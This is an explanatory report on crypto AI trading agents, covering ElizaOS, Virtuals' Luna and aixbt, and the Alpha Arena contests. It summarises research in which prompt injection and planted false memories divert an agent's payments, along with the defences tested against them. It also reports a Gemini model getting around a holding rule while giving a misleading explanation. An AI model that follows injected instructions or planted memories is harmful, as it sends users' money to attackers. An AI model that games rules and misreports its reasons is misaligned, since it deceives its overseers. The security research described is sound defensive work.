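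An "ElizaOS-based" agent shares this basic software with other such agents and may share their bugs. The label doesn't specify which model the agent runs on, what data it sees, whether it has a wallet or whether a person approves its trades, so one agent's profits are very weak evidence of how another will perform. Walters' own two agents ran on the same code, but he intended Marc AIndreessen to be a community investor and DegenSpartanAI to be an aggressive trader.

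Patlan and colleagues write that bots built with ElizaOS together managed over $25 million. The project's website gives the same figure for the DAO's assets, so the figure may well describe a single treasury that people mostly managed.

### False memories

Patlan and colleagues tested whether outsiders could make such agents misdirect money. In a first test, a stranger's message on X got an ElizaOS agent to send a small amount of real ether (0.001). Telling the model to treat outside messages as information rather than instructions stopped this simple attack.

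The researchers then tested false memories, which are fabricated records in the database that the software uses to give the model its history. The warnings that had worked before failed against them. The agent's memory was shared between platforms and users, so a false record from Discord affected a payment that somebody requested on X. The key stayed secret and the wallet plugin carried out its instructions correctly, but the model could not check whether its history was true.

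To measure the problem more widely, the researchers built a simulated test called CrAIBench. It has 166 tasks, including transfers, trades and DAO votes, and more than 500 attempts to divert the agent from what the user wanted. They ran the longer tasks on four models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. More capable models resisted better, and Sonnet 3.7 rejected nearly all the malicious instructions that arrived in outside data. False memories were much harder to resist, succeeding 55.1% of the time even against the most advanced reasoning model in the study. These models are now old, so the success rates may not hold for current ones.

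The researchers compared two main kinds of defence:

- Prompts told the model to ignore suspicious instructions or to ask the user before any payment. These helped a lot against malicious outside data but little against false memories. In a separate test on a smaller model, such prompts prevented only around 30% of the false-memory attacks.
- Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, worked far better. The team took 2,199 blockchain requests, added versions of them that contained false memories, and trained that smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on these along with 3,000 harmless requests from the same general collection. The success rate of the attacks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, or from about 103 of 121 attempts to 2. The model also remained slightly better than before at ordinary tasks.

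The second result is impressive, but it comes from single-step tasks and from attacks similar to those in the training data. An attacker who knew about the training might find an attack it didn't cover. Even a 1.7% failure rate is worrying for an agent that controls a wallet. If an attacker could make 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.983^50, or about 58%.

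Patlan and colleagues also recommend checking stored records for tampering before an agent relies on them. They discuss removing the agent's ability to send funds, which is safe but defeats the purpose of a trading agent. A contract like DX Terminal Pro's, which permits swaps but no withdrawals, is a compromise. A deceived agent could still make a terrible trade, but it couldn't send the balance to a stranger.

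### A new name, a new token and a lawsuit

On 28 January 2025, Chris Dixon of a16z's crypto arm disclosed that the firm had demanded that the project change its name because "ai16z" was causing confusion. Walters renamed it ElizaOS. By March the token had lost 92% of its peak price. Later that year its market value was about $100 million, according to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's X*.

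Between October and November 2025 the project replaced the ai16z token with a new one, also called ElizaOS. Claim Depot, citing the lawsuit, says this increased the supply from 1.1 billion to 11 billion. Assodigitale's *Eliza, il fondatore dichiara morto il token*, an Italian report that cites the migration documents, gives an increase from 6.6 billion to 11 billion. The two are consistent if each old token became six new ones, which would turn 1.1 billion old tokens into 6.6 billion new ones and make the other 4.4 billion an addition to the supply.

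A holder's share of the supply mattered more than their number of tokens. Someone with 1% of the old supply had 11 million tokens and would have received 66 million new ones, but their share would have fallen to 0.6%. The lawsuit alleges that the extra 40% went to insiders, including 15% to undisclosed private investors and 10% to the team and contributors, and that the project hadn't told the public beforehand.

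The fund was originally due to expire in the same period, but it evidently didn't pay out everything then, since the project still had a treasury to give up in 2026.

The law firm Burwick Law filed the suit in a federal court in New York in April 2026 on behalf of people who had bought the token. Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud* gives the case number as 1:26-cv-3238. The defendants included Walters, his company Eliza Labs and the DAO. The complaint's main allegation was that they marketed the fund as governed by an independent AI agent when insiders controlled it. The plaintiff also accused them of using a16z's reputation and alleged that a wallet linked to a managing partner sold shortly before Walters announced another token in November 2024. According to the complaint, at least 3,945 wallets lost money. One trader had made $39 million by 11 January 2025.

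Walters announced a settlement in August 2026, under which the project handed its remaining treasury and available funds to a group of holders. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that he called their claim "ridiculous" but that the project couldn't afford to fight it. He also denied having profited. According to Assodigitale, he said he had never sold his ai16z holdings and had earned a salary similar to the other engineers'.

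No court decided whether the claims of autonomy were fraudulent, and both sides could have cited the project's own documents. The FAQ in October 2024 showed that autonomous trading was still to come, but the launch statement, or the top of the website three months later, would have led readers to think it had already started.

Walters declared the token dead, announced that the foundation behind it was closing and said he would continue the software without one. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the token's market value at about $305,000, down from $2.5 billion at its peak. The lower figure probably covers only the old ai16z token, which Coinbase still lists with a supply of 1.1 billion, and leaves out the value of the replacement tokens.

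## Luna, aixbt and the Virtuals platform

Virtuals Protocol, a rival to ElizaOS, opened its agent launches in October 2024. Anyone could pay a small fee to create an agent along with a token for other people to trade. The token was the main attraction, whereas people can run an ElizaOS agent without issuing one. Two of the Virtuals agents became famous: Luna, a virtual pop star with a crypto wallet, and aixbt, a commentator on the crypto market.

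### How an agent becomes a token

Virtuals runs mainly on Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, and has its own currency, VIRTUAL. In the original design, buyers needed VIRTUAL to buy a new agent's token. *Virtuals*, a guide in the documentation of an agent project, puts the creation fee at 100 VIRTUAL, then about $150. A launch went as follows:

1. The software created one billion tokens and put them all in a pool that sold them by formula. The formula is called a bonding curve. It raises the price with every purchase and lowers it with every sale.
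2. The creator could buy first, as part of the launch.
3. Other people then bought from the pool or sold back to it, paying a fee of 1%.
4. Once the pool had taken in 42,000 VIRTUAL, the token "graduated". The software moved the VIRTUAL and the unsold tokens to a pool on Uniswap, a public exchange, and locked them there. Forkast, a crypto news site, gives the length of the lock as ten years, which stops a creator from running off with the pool.

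Graduation also changed the agent's label from "prototype" to "sentient". The label was based on token sales, not the model's abilities. According to *Graduation*, a guide from another project called VaderAI, the agent then got access to GAME, the platform's software for running agents.

The curve is the constant-product formula from the memecoin example earlier, with one change. The pool starts with a billion tokens and no VIRTUAL, but the formula treats it as if it already held 6,000 VIRTUAL. The product is therefore 6 trillion. If buyers spend S VIRTUAL in total, 1% goes in fees, and the number of tokens they receive is:

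1,000,000,000 − 6,000,000,000,000 / (6,000 + 0.99 × S)

The price is the VIRTUAL in the formula divided by the tokens left, and the market value is a billion times the price. The results match the guide's figures, which are converted to dollars at about $1.50 per VIRTUAL.

| Total spent | Share of tokens sold | Market value in VIRTUAL | Market value in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 6,000 | $9,000 |
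| 2,000 VIRTUAL ($3,000) | 24.8% | 10,600 | $16,000 |
| 42,000 VIRTUAL ($63,000) | 87.4% | 377,000 | $565,000 |

Suppose a creator spends the first 2,000 VIRTUAL and other people spend the next 40,000. The creator's tokens cost $3,000 and now have a quoted value of about $140,000. If the creator sells them all back to the pool just before graduation, the formula pays out about 31,200 VIRTUAL after the fee, or $47,000. That is a third of the quoted value but more than 15 times the cost. The pool then holds about 10,000 VIRTUAL for everyone else, who spent 40,000.

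This calculation includes nothing about the agent, so the price doesn't directly depend on how well the agent trades or whether it is even running. Buyers may pay more for an agent they admire, but their money goes into the pool, not the agent's wallet.

The dollar price of an agent's token can also rise without anyone buying the token. Because the pool holds VIRTUAL, the $565,000 in the table would become $1.13 million if VIRTUAL's price doubled. Many new launches could raise VIRTUAL's price, since buyers of every new token first need VIRTUAL. When VIRTUAL falls, the dollar prices of agent tokens fall too.

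### Who earns when the price rises

Early buyers gain the most if they sell in time. Coinone, a Korean exchange, said in a May 2025 summary of the platform's white paper that there was no insider allocation. This was formally true of the original curve, but a creator could buy a quarter of the supply for $3,000 before anyone else, and so had little need for an allocation.

In April 2025, Virtuals introduced a different method, Genesis, which DWF Labs, a crypto trading and investment firm, described as a replacement for the curve. According to McMenamin, Mratinic and Dominguez of Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, Genesis gave 50% of the billion tokens to the team and 37.5% to presale buyers. The remaining 12.5% went into a public pool with the 42,000 VIRTUAL raised in the presale. Presale buyers therefore paid a third of the opening price.

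Automated traders known as snipers then raced to buy first. A sniper who spent 42,000 VIRTUAL at the opening would get 62.5 million tokens, half of those in the pool, and push the price to four times its starting level. At the new quoted price, the tokens would be worth twice what the sniper paid, but the sniper could make a real profit only by selling them to later buyers.

Virtuals responded by making the first purchase itself and giving the tokens to people who had locked up VIRTUAL. McMenamin and colleagues estimate that, across all the launches they counted, these purchases were up by more than $7.5 million in total one minute after launch and by more than $6 million after a day. The estimate comes from Nethermind, which sells protocol design and was proposing its own remedies, but it gives a fair idea of how much money went to whoever bought first, without any agent having to do anything.

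Even graduation was weak evidence of public interest. Code4rena's *Virtuals Protocol Findings & Analysis Report* (2025), a security audit of the platform's contracts, showed that a founder could force it with a flash loan, a loan taken out and repaid within a single transaction. The founder would borrow VIRTUAL, buy enough tokens to trigger graduation, sell them in the new pool and repay the loan. In a simulated test, this cost the borrower about 2,800 of an initial 100,000 VIRTUAL. A token that no outsider had bought could then qualify for a share of the platform's rewards.

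Trading fees provided a steadier income. Blockworks' *Virtuals* says that the platform kept the 1% fee on curve trades, while fees after graduation were for the agent's owner, to cover the agent's running costs. Forkast, however, says that creators received 70% of the curve fee. The audited contract sent curve fees to the platform's treasury, which supports Blockworks' account. LeoDex's *Virtuals Protocol launches four modular token options for founders* says that by June 2026 the split was 70% for the creator and 30% for the treasury on all the standard launch types.

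These fees depend on how much people trade, so a creator can earn well from a token even as its price collapses. The fees also didn't always go to the people running the agents. Alea Research reports in *Spotlight* that Virtuals had accumulated nearly 13 million VIRTUAL in fees from graduated tokens and planned to spend it over 30 days on buying agents' tokens, which supports the tokens' prices but doesn't pay for servers.

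An agent itself earns income only when people pay to use it, however much its token rises. Forkast says each request to the model incurs a charge in VIRTUAL, which goes into the agent's wallet. According to CoinMarketCap's *What Is Virtuals Protocol*, the system then uses this income to buy and destroy the agent's token. This connects the agent's work to the token's price.

A token also doesn't necessarily give its holder a share of the business. Coin Bureau, a crypto education site, says in its guide to Virtuals that ownership of the company, its software and its revenue depends on each project's terms.

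### Luna's wallet

Luna began as an AI version of a K-pop idol that sang, danced and talked to fans. By January 2025 it had more than 950,000 followers on TikTok and 50,000 on X, according to the interview programme When Shift Happens (2025). Its software could send money from a wallet on Base, which Luna used to tip fans. It also picked and paid the winners of a mural contest, and supporters described this as the first case of an AI hiring people.

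Luna's best-known payment was $1 in cryptocurrency to another agent, Stix. On 19 December 2024, Luna posted on X that it needed an image, and Stix offered to make one. Luna paid and received the picture. BitDegree's *AI Agents Go Solo* described this as the first autonomous crypto transaction between two AI agents, with no humans involved.

That may be true of the exchange itself, but people had created both agents, given Luna access to money and written the software that turned its output into payments. Whoever ran that software could have capped or stopped the payments. The purchase shows that Luna could choose and complete a small transaction, which Truth Terminal could not do. A dollar is too little to show how Luna would have handled a substantial budget.

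The platform's contracts create a wallet for each graduating agent and tie control of it to an NFT, a unique token on the blockchain. In the code that Code4rena examined, the NFT goes to an address called the vault. Whoever controls that address can also control the wallet, so an agent "with its own wallet" may share it with an administrator. Luna, an early agent, may have paid from a different kind of wallet, but its fans would have needed to check who controlled that wallet before treating the money as Luna's alone.

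### How good were aixbt's picks?

aixbt posted opinions about crypto tokens on X, and people who held enough of its own token could use a more detailed research tool. It was mainly a commentator, so the returns people quote for it are the hypothetical results of following its posts, not money that it made by trading.

BeInCrypto's *AI Agent AiXBT Shilled 416 Tokens With a 48% Win Rate* reported the broadest count, in January 2025. Of the 416 tokens that aixbt had promoted, 48% had risen, and the average return was 19%. Since fewer than half rose, the winners must have gained much more on average than the losers lost. If the losers fell by an average of 20%, the winners must have risen by an average of about 61%.

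These figures came without a benchmark, so they can't show whether aixbt chose well. If similar tokens rose by 30% over the same period, a 19% return would be poor. A useful benchmark would be the return over the same days on tokens of the same size and type that aixbt had not mentioned.

CryptoRank described a smaller test that allows a rough comparison with the market. A trader followed 117 of aixbt's picks during a relatively bad week for the market and got an average return of 24.18%. AI tokens gained 54% and memecoins 49%, while the worst pick lost 37.5%. This is a good result, but it covers one brief period, and the general market is a poor benchmark for small tokens because their prices swing far more.

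Some of the gains may also have come from aixbt's own influence. Khemani (2025), in *Analyzing the performance, technical features and potential value accumulation path*, judged that aixbt did cause price jumps, especially for AI tokens with a market value below $100 million. That makes its record harder to interpret. Suppose a token costs $1.00 when aixbt recommends it, jumps to $1.20 as followers buy, and settles at $1.10. The record shows a 10% gain, but a follower who bought at $1.20 has lost 8%. Anyone who knew about the post beforehand could have made 20%.

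### The theft of 55 ether

At 2 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025, an attacker got into the dashboard that aixbt's team used to control the agent and queued two replies. About 55 ether left one of the agent's wallets, a loss that the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* values at about $106,200.

aixbt's maintainer, who goes by the name rxbt, published an account that Digital Money Box's *Hacker Exploits AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH* reproduces. It blamed the access to the dashboard and said that nobody had manipulated the AI. The money came from a "simulacrum wallet", separate from the agent's core systems. The team moved to new servers, changed its keys and suspended the dashboard while it improved security.

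rxbt wrote that the hacker queued "replies", but OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, refers to malicious prompts. The difference matters for judging the model, which could in principle refuse a malicious prompt but would have no chance to refuse a finished reply inserted by an attacker. If rxbt's account is right, the wallet evidently acted on what appeared to be aixbt's words without checking where they came from.

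rxbt had an obvious interest in clearing the model, since aixbt's token depended on its reputation. The explanation is still plausible, and the OECD entry also attributes the theft to unauthorised access to the dashboard. It doesn't make the system look much better, though. Patlan and colleagues had to deceive a model to divert its payments, whereas this attacker could apparently go around it. A better model would not have helped. A cap on the size of payments or a list of approved recipients, enforced by code that the dashboard could not change, might have saved most of the money.

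### More agents, lower fees

Virtuals earned most when interest in AI tokens was at its height. DefiLlama's *Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)*, a page on a site that tracks crypto projects, gives these fees by quarter:

| Quarter | Fees |
|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | about $20 million |
| January to March 2025 | $19.5 million |
| April to June 2025 | $10.76 million |
| July to September 2025 | $7.01 million |
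| October to December 2025, incomplete | $8.36 million |

At a rate of 1%, the $19.5 million in fees corresponds to nearly $2 billion of trading in early 2025. By the third quarter, fees had fallen by almost two thirds.

The number of agents, meanwhile, grew. In 2025, QuickNode, a blockchain infrastructure company, counted more than 6,000 agents with tokens on Virtuals. LeoDex reported more than 44,000 agent projects by June 2026. Both are running totals of launches, so they include agents that nobody uses any more.

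In 2026 DefiLlama valued the full supply of one billion VIRTUAL tokens at about $437 million, or 44 cents each, about 70% below the $1.50 in the launch guide. An agent's token whose price in VIRTUAL had not changed would also have lost about 70% of its dollar price.

Virtuals has also tried to get agents to earn money by working for one another. Its Agent Commerce Protocol, which was still awaiting its beta release when Coinone described it in May 2025, lets one agent find another and agree on terms for a job. A contract holds the payment in escrow and releases it after the work is done and evaluated. Coin Bureau notes that an agent can now do paid work on Virtuals without having a token.

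Blockworks reports that, for agents with a token, 60% of the fee for a job goes to the agent's team and 30% towards buying the token. Paid work is a sounder reason for the token's price to rise than publicity, but teams could abuse the system by hiring their own agents. A team that paid $100 for such a job would get $60 back, and another $30 would support a token it probably owned. A large volume of payments between agents would therefore not prove that outsiders wanted the work.

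Tiger Research, a crypto research firm optimistic about Virtuals, wrote in September 2026 that the platform had once earned its revenue from issuing and trading tokens and was expanding into funding robotics companies. DefiLlama's 2026 measure of the platform's fees still consists of charges on token trading and launches.

Luna now sells publicity for other crypto tokens. QuickNode's listing of agents on a public register describes it as a "brand ambassador" for crypto projects that offers to produce memes, token artwork and music videos with the help of other agents. The listing shows four pieces of feedback from three clients, including a score of 40, presumably out of 100, for a video promoting a memecoin. Luna may have had other customers who left no feedback.

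## Alpha Arena's first season on crypto futures

Nof1, the research company behind Alpha Arena, gave six language models $10,000 each in October 2025 and let them trade crypto futures for 17 days. The accounts traded nothing else, so donated memecoins or an agent's own token could not inflate the results. Blockworks wrote that Alpha Arena was what Virtuals, ai16z and the Truth Terminal coins should have been. Two models made a profit and four lost heavily, and the total fell from $60,000 to about $43,000.

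### What the models had to work with

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. They could trade perpetual futures on bitcoin, ether, SOL, BNB, XRP and Dogecoin on the Hyperliquid exchange. The season ended at 5 p.m. New York time on 3 November, when it was already 4 November in China, so reports give both dates.

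Nof1 gave every model the same instructions and data format and did no extra training. It turned on the highest available reasoning setting, which makes a model work through a problem at length before answering, for every model except Qwen3-Max, the eventual winner.

For each coin, the prompt listed ten recent prices at three-minute intervals and indicators calculated over three-minute and four-hour periods. It also gave the funding rate and the open interest, which is the total size of the contracts outstanding. The models received no news and could not search the web, so a government's announcement of new crypto rules could affect their trades only by moving prices.

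Nof1 made the contest hard on purpose. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* quotes Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, as saying that language models don't handle series of numbers very well, "but that's all the context we gave them".

At each call, a model could open a long or short position, hold or close, but it could not add to a position or partly close one. Leverage could go up to 20 times, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contest. The models received their open positions and the exit plans for them, but no record of earlier trades. After losing money on three bitcoin trades, for example, a model would receive its lower balance but no information about the trades that had reduced it.

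Nof1 told the models to maximise profit but also showed each one its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, hoping to discourage reckless trading. This probably did little to limit leverage. Doubling a position doubles both the expected profit and the size of the swings, so the ratio stays about the same until fees or a liquidation change it.

### Claude's bitcoin trade

Nof1 published the details of one of Claude's trades. At 10:10 a.m. New York time on 19 October, Claude's account was worth $10,259. It already held a long position in XRP worth about $12,400 and had $8,309 in free cash.

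Claude decided to go long on bitcoin with 40% of the free cash, or about $3,323, at 20 times leverage. That would give a position of about $66,500. At the quoted price of $107,982.50, this comes to 0.616 bitcoin, and Claude ordered 0.62. The order went through at $108,026, so the position's full size, known as its notional value, was:

0.62 × $108,026 = $66,976

This was about 6.5 times the account's value. With the XRP position, Claude's total exposure was nearly 7.7 times the account's value, so a 1% fall in both coins would have cost it almost 8% of its money.

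Claude also set two prices at which the position would close automatically. The stop-loss was $106,361, and the profit target was $111,000. These are the possible results before fees, along with the result at the liquidation price that the software displayed later:

| Bitcoin price | Profit or loss on 0.62 bitcoin | Share of the $10,259 account |
|---|---|---|
| $111,000 (target) | +$1,844 | +18.0% |
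| $106,361 (stop) | −$1,032 | −10.1% |
| $103,972 (liquidation) | −$2,513 | −24.5% |

Claude estimated that it was risking $997, or 1.5% of the $66,500 it planned to spend. The real figure was $35 higher because Claude had rounded the quantity up and bought at slightly above the quoted price. The stop was well above the liquidation price, so it would normally have closed the position before liquidation, but a very sudden fall could still have caused a larger loss.

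The target was further from the entry price than the stop was, so the trade did not need to succeed most of the time. If p is the chance of reaching the target first, the average profit is zero when:

p × 1,844 = (1 − p) × 1,032

This gives p = 0.36. If bitcoin's price moved at random with no upward or downward trend, the chance of reaching the target first would also be 36%, and after fees the trade would lose slightly on average. Claude therefore needed some ability to predict the price to profit on average. It reported a confidence of 0.72, but one winning trade isn't enough to tell whether that was justified.

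Claude was not very careful in its written reasons. It said bitcoin was recovering from being "oversold", which traders usually take to mean a reading below 30 on the relative strength index, a 0-to-100 scale that compares recent rises and falls. The lowest four-hour reading in the prompt was 35.8. Claude also mentioned a 20-day average for ether, but the harness's averages covered 20 periods, which is either an hour or a little over three days.

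Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the software called Claude 443 times, and Claude chose to hold each time. At that rate, about one call every 2.1 minutes, each model would make roughly 11,500 decisions over the season.

Holding the position was fairly easy because the stop and target orders were already in place and every prompt repeated the exit plan. But a small chance of error matters when a model makes the same choice hundreds of times. With a 1% chance of closing the position at each call, Claude would have had about a 1.2% chance (0.99^443) of holding 443 times in a row.

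Just before the trade ended, bitcoin was at $110,857.50, Claude's bitcoin position had gained $1,756, and its account was worth $12,296. Claude's gains since the purchase came to $2,083, including those from a later ether position and the further rise in XRP. The account had grown by only $2,037, and trading fees and funding payments probably explain most of the $46 difference. Bitcoin then reached $111,000, and the position closed automatically.

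Claude finished the contest with $6,919, about 44% less than it had that morning.

### The final balances

Protos gives each model's profit or loss in dollars, which leads to these balances:

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | −56.7% |
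| GPT-5 | $3,733 | −62.7% |
| All six | $43,171 | −28.0% |

The percentages match those in Sina. Malik (2025), in *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models*, also gives Qwen's return as 22.32%.

Another reported figure for GPT-5, $4,126, would mean a loss of only 58.7%. It may well come from the live leaderboard at a different time, because the value of an open leveraged position changes constantly. The rules of one betting market on the contest, given in Accrue's *Alpha Arena AI trading competition winner?*, specified the account value shown at 5 p.m. on 3 November.

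GPT-5's account was down 75% at one point in the contest, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*. The account therefore grew by about half between then and the end, but still finished last.

The pooled loss of 28% is what happened to the organiser's $60,000. The geometric mean gives a better idea of what would happen to someone who kept reinvesting. It comes from multiplying the six final balances, each as a fraction of $10,000, and taking the sixth root:

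(1.2232 × 1.0489 × 0.6919 × 0.5469 × 0.4329 × 0.3733)^(1/6) = 0.654

The geometric mean of the six results is a loss of 34.6%. An account that went through all six in sequence would keep about 7.8% of its starting value. The geometric mean is worse than the pooled result because recovering from a large loss takes an even larger percentage gain. GPT-5 would have needed a gain of 168% to get back to $10,000.

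The leaders' balances had been much higher a week earlier. ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* reported after nine days that DeepSeek had $22,031 and Qwen had $18,014. Protos says both had doubled their money by 27 October. DeepSeek then lost more than half of its balance. Qwen, which had briefly led earlier in the contest, finished first.

Both had done well while the market was rising. When Blockworks looked at the accounts during the contest, every model was long, with leverage of 8 to 20 times. Large cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together, so the six models were largely making the same bet. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) found that random trading with similar leverage produced results much like the models', which is a good reason to be cautious about treating the ranking as a measure of skill.

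### Six trading habits

The models behaved quite differently under the same instructions. Nof1 had noticed most of these habits in test runs before the contest:

- Qwen took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's or Gemini's, and set its stops and targets closest to the purchase price. It usually had only one or two positions open.
- Claude also kept to one or two positions and rarely went short.
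- Gemini traded most often and went short much more readily than Claude. In the test runs, it was also more likely to abandon its exit plan and close a position early.
- Grok went short fairly often too. It had the longest holding times in the test runs and, like DeepSeek, set its stops and targets far from the purchase price.
- GPT-5 reported the lowest confidence in its trades, and Qwen reported the highest.

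During the contest, Blockworks reported that Qwen held a single position, a $42,720 long bet on ether at 20 times leverage. Bitcoin Magazine's *Alpha Arena Reveals AI Trading Flaws* described Gemini as short on every available coin. Blockworks had seen it long, so it must have changed sides. The Bitcoin Magazine article also says Grok had been long on Dogecoin for most of the contest so far.

Gemini made 238 trades, or about 14 a day. Qwen made 43 and Claude 38. Infrequent trading evidently did not guarantee a profit, since Qwen made one but Claude lost almost a third of its money.

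According to Protos, only 25% to 30% of each model's trades made money. To break even at a 25% win rate, the average win must be three times the average loss, and at 30% it must be about 2.3 times. Claude's bitcoin trade would have gained only 1.8 times as much at its target as it would have lost at its stop. Repeating that trade with a 30% win rate would lose an average of about $169 per trade, before fees.

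Qwen paid the most in fees, $1,654, and Gemini paid $1,331. Qwen paid about $38 per trade and Gemini less than $6, because exchanges charge a percentage of a position's size and Qwen's positions were far larger. Without fees, Qwen's profit would have been about $3,886, so fees reduced it by more than 40%. Frequent trading was expensive for Gemini, but most of its loss came from the trades themselves, and it would still have lost about $4,340 without fees.

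Azhang compared these patterns to an investing "personality". Ross suspects they merely reflect each model's slight preferences for certain words. Either way, someone choosing a model for a trading account would need to know its habits. A model that rarely goes short will probably do badly in a falling market, even if it follows every instruction.

### What confused the models

Small changes to the prompt often had large effects during development. In an early version, Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them in the opposite order, even though Nof1 had explained the order in the prompt. The series 103, 102, 101, 100 meant the price was rising, but a model that read it oldest first would interpret it as a fall and might go short. Nof1 fixed the problem by reversing the lists, and it also stated the order in capital letters in the contest prompt.

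The prompt also caused trouble by using "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably. The models sometimes guessed the meaning correctly and sometimes failed to settle on an action. Nof1 accepted that the wording was unclear but thought a reliable agent should make a sensible assumption and continue.

Some models had trouble with their own plans. GPT-5 wrote an exit condition containing the phrase "EMA20 reclaim", which presumably meant the price climbing back above its 20-period average, but later could not determine how to apply it. It no longer had access to the reasoning behind the phrase, so it had to interpret its own note without that context.

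A smaller Qwen model that was not in the contest bought at 4,463.70 and planned to sell after a 0.5% gain. It wrote the target as 4,477.47, a gain of only 0.3%, when the correct figure was about 4,486. The model later detected the mistake but held the position instead of taking the profit. A simple calculator in the harness could have prevented the error.

Fees were the main obstacle in the early runs. The models traded too often and took profits too small to cover them. If an exchange charges 0.05% of a position's size to open it and the same to close it, a price gain of 0.1% earns nothing. Higher leverage doesn't help, because it increases the gain and the fees in the same proportion. At 20 times leverage, the two fees would take 2% of the money backing the trade.

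Nof1 used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, for testing. In one version of the harness, Nof1 allowed it no more than three holds in a row to make it trade more actively. Nof1 also showed the model its recent actions, asked it for a one-line explanation of each decision and added an action that set a trading plan without placing a trade.

The model's private reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. It then set a trading plan, gave a neutral explanation for the change and went straight back to holding, technically following the rule while avoiding its purpose.

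Nof1 fairly calls this rule-gaming, but the rule was also a bad one. Claude held its bitcoin position 443 times in a row and made money, whereas this rule would have forced it to do something else at every fourth call. The misleading explanation is more worrying, because a supervisor who read only that line would have thought the model had reconsidered its strategy when it was getting around a restriction.

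### How much Nof1 decided

Nof1 says the models traded with "zero human intervention", and Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* also reported that they had no human input. This seems accurate for individual trades during the season. Each model chose the coin, direction, size, leverage and exit prices, and the software placed the order without human approval. Truth Terminal and the ai16z fund never demonstrated anything comparable.

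Nof1 made the other important decisions. It set the goal, provided the money, and picked the six coins, the indicators and the interval between calls. It also ran the software that placed the orders, so it could presumably have stopped a model at any time, and it almost certainly controlled the accounts.

After fees ruined the early runs, Nof1 rewrote the prompt before the contest began. The new prompt required an exit plan for every trade and encouraged fewer, larger positions. Nof1 also introduced leverage and linked the size of each position to the model's stated confidence.

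This last change is questionable, because Nof1 found that confidence seemed unrelated to trading results. A model that habitually reports high confidence would take bigger risks without having better information. Qwen reported the highest confidence and also took the largest positions. The instructions may therefore have turned a difference in how the models report confidence into a larger difference in how much they risked.

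Leverage had an even larger effect on the results. Nof1 allowed it because perpetual futures are designed for it and because it would test how well the models controlled risk and produce results faster. If Claude had put its $10,259 into bitcoin at the same price without borrowing, it would have made about $282 at the target or lost about $158 at the stop. With leverage, it stood to make $1,844 or lose $1,032. The models chose how much leverage to use, but without any, the contest would probably have ended with much smaller gains and losses.

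The season can partly separate a model's own tendencies from the effects of the prompt, though Sina argues that it can't. All six models received the same instructions, so the differences between Qwen and Gemini must come largely from the models and partly from chance. Habits that all six shared, such as taking large positions, could easily come from the prompt. A different prompt might also change the models' order, and Nof1 saw the rankings vary between its own runs.

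In 2026, Azhang said in Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* that "LLMs can’t really make money by themselves" and that they needed a sophisticated harness and data platform to have any chance. His company plans to launch a platform on which people can build their own trading agents, so he has a reason to stress the harness, but the early runs support him, because the same kinds of models traded very differently after people rewrote their instructions.

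During the season, Nof1 published the market data and account reports it sent to each model, along with the model's replies. It did not publish the system prompt, which contained the fixed instructions on fees and position sizes, so viewers could not judge exactly how much those instructions influenced the trades.

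## Alpha Arena's stock season and what short contests can prove

Nof1 ran a second round of Alpha Arena, called Season 1.5, for about two weeks in November and December 2025. Eight models traded assets tied to US technology stocks in four contests at once. Nof1 wrote different instructions for each contest and gave every model $10,000 in each, for a total of 32 accounts and $320,000. Business Standard reports that only six accounts made a profit and that the 32 together lost about a third of their money.

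The best account gained 34.59%, but a lucky trader could easily do as well in two weeks, so the gain doesn't prove skill. Every short trading contest has the same problem.

### Shares or synthetic tokens

According to Sina, the models traded on a platform called trade.xyz, using synthetic tokens that follow the prices of Tesla, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Palantir and the Nasdaq-100 index. They almost certainly owned no shares, although ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) said they would invest only in US stocks, and Limitless, a technology podcast, said they traded "real stocks".

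Sina's review is a reposted article, so it is a fairly weak source, but it names the platform and the instruments. Its account also fits the contest better, because Gemini readily went short and one contest required high leverage on every trade. Short selling and high leverage are both easier with synthetic assets than with ordinary shares. The tokens have their own liquidity and settlement rules, so they can be expensive to trade even when the shares are cheap.

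Six of the eight models came from the same companies as in the first season, some in newer versions such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The newcomers were Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a secret model from a leading laboratory. The secret model was evidently xAI's Grok 4.20, since Limitless says the winner was a mystery and it turned out to be Grok 4.20.

### Four sets of instructions

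In the first season, all the models had the same goal, so it was hard to tell which of their shared habits came from the prompt. Season 1.5 was a chance to test whether a more modest goal makes a model trade more carefully.

| Contest | Main instructions | Grok 4.20's return |
|---|---|---|
| New Baseline | Trade with news, market data, memory and a chance to learn from past results | +0.48% |
| Monk Mode | Preserve capital, limit losses strictly and trade less | +3.66% |
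| Situational Awareness | Try to finish first, with rivals' results and rankings visible | +34.59% |
| Max Leverage | Use high leverage on every trade | +1.93% |

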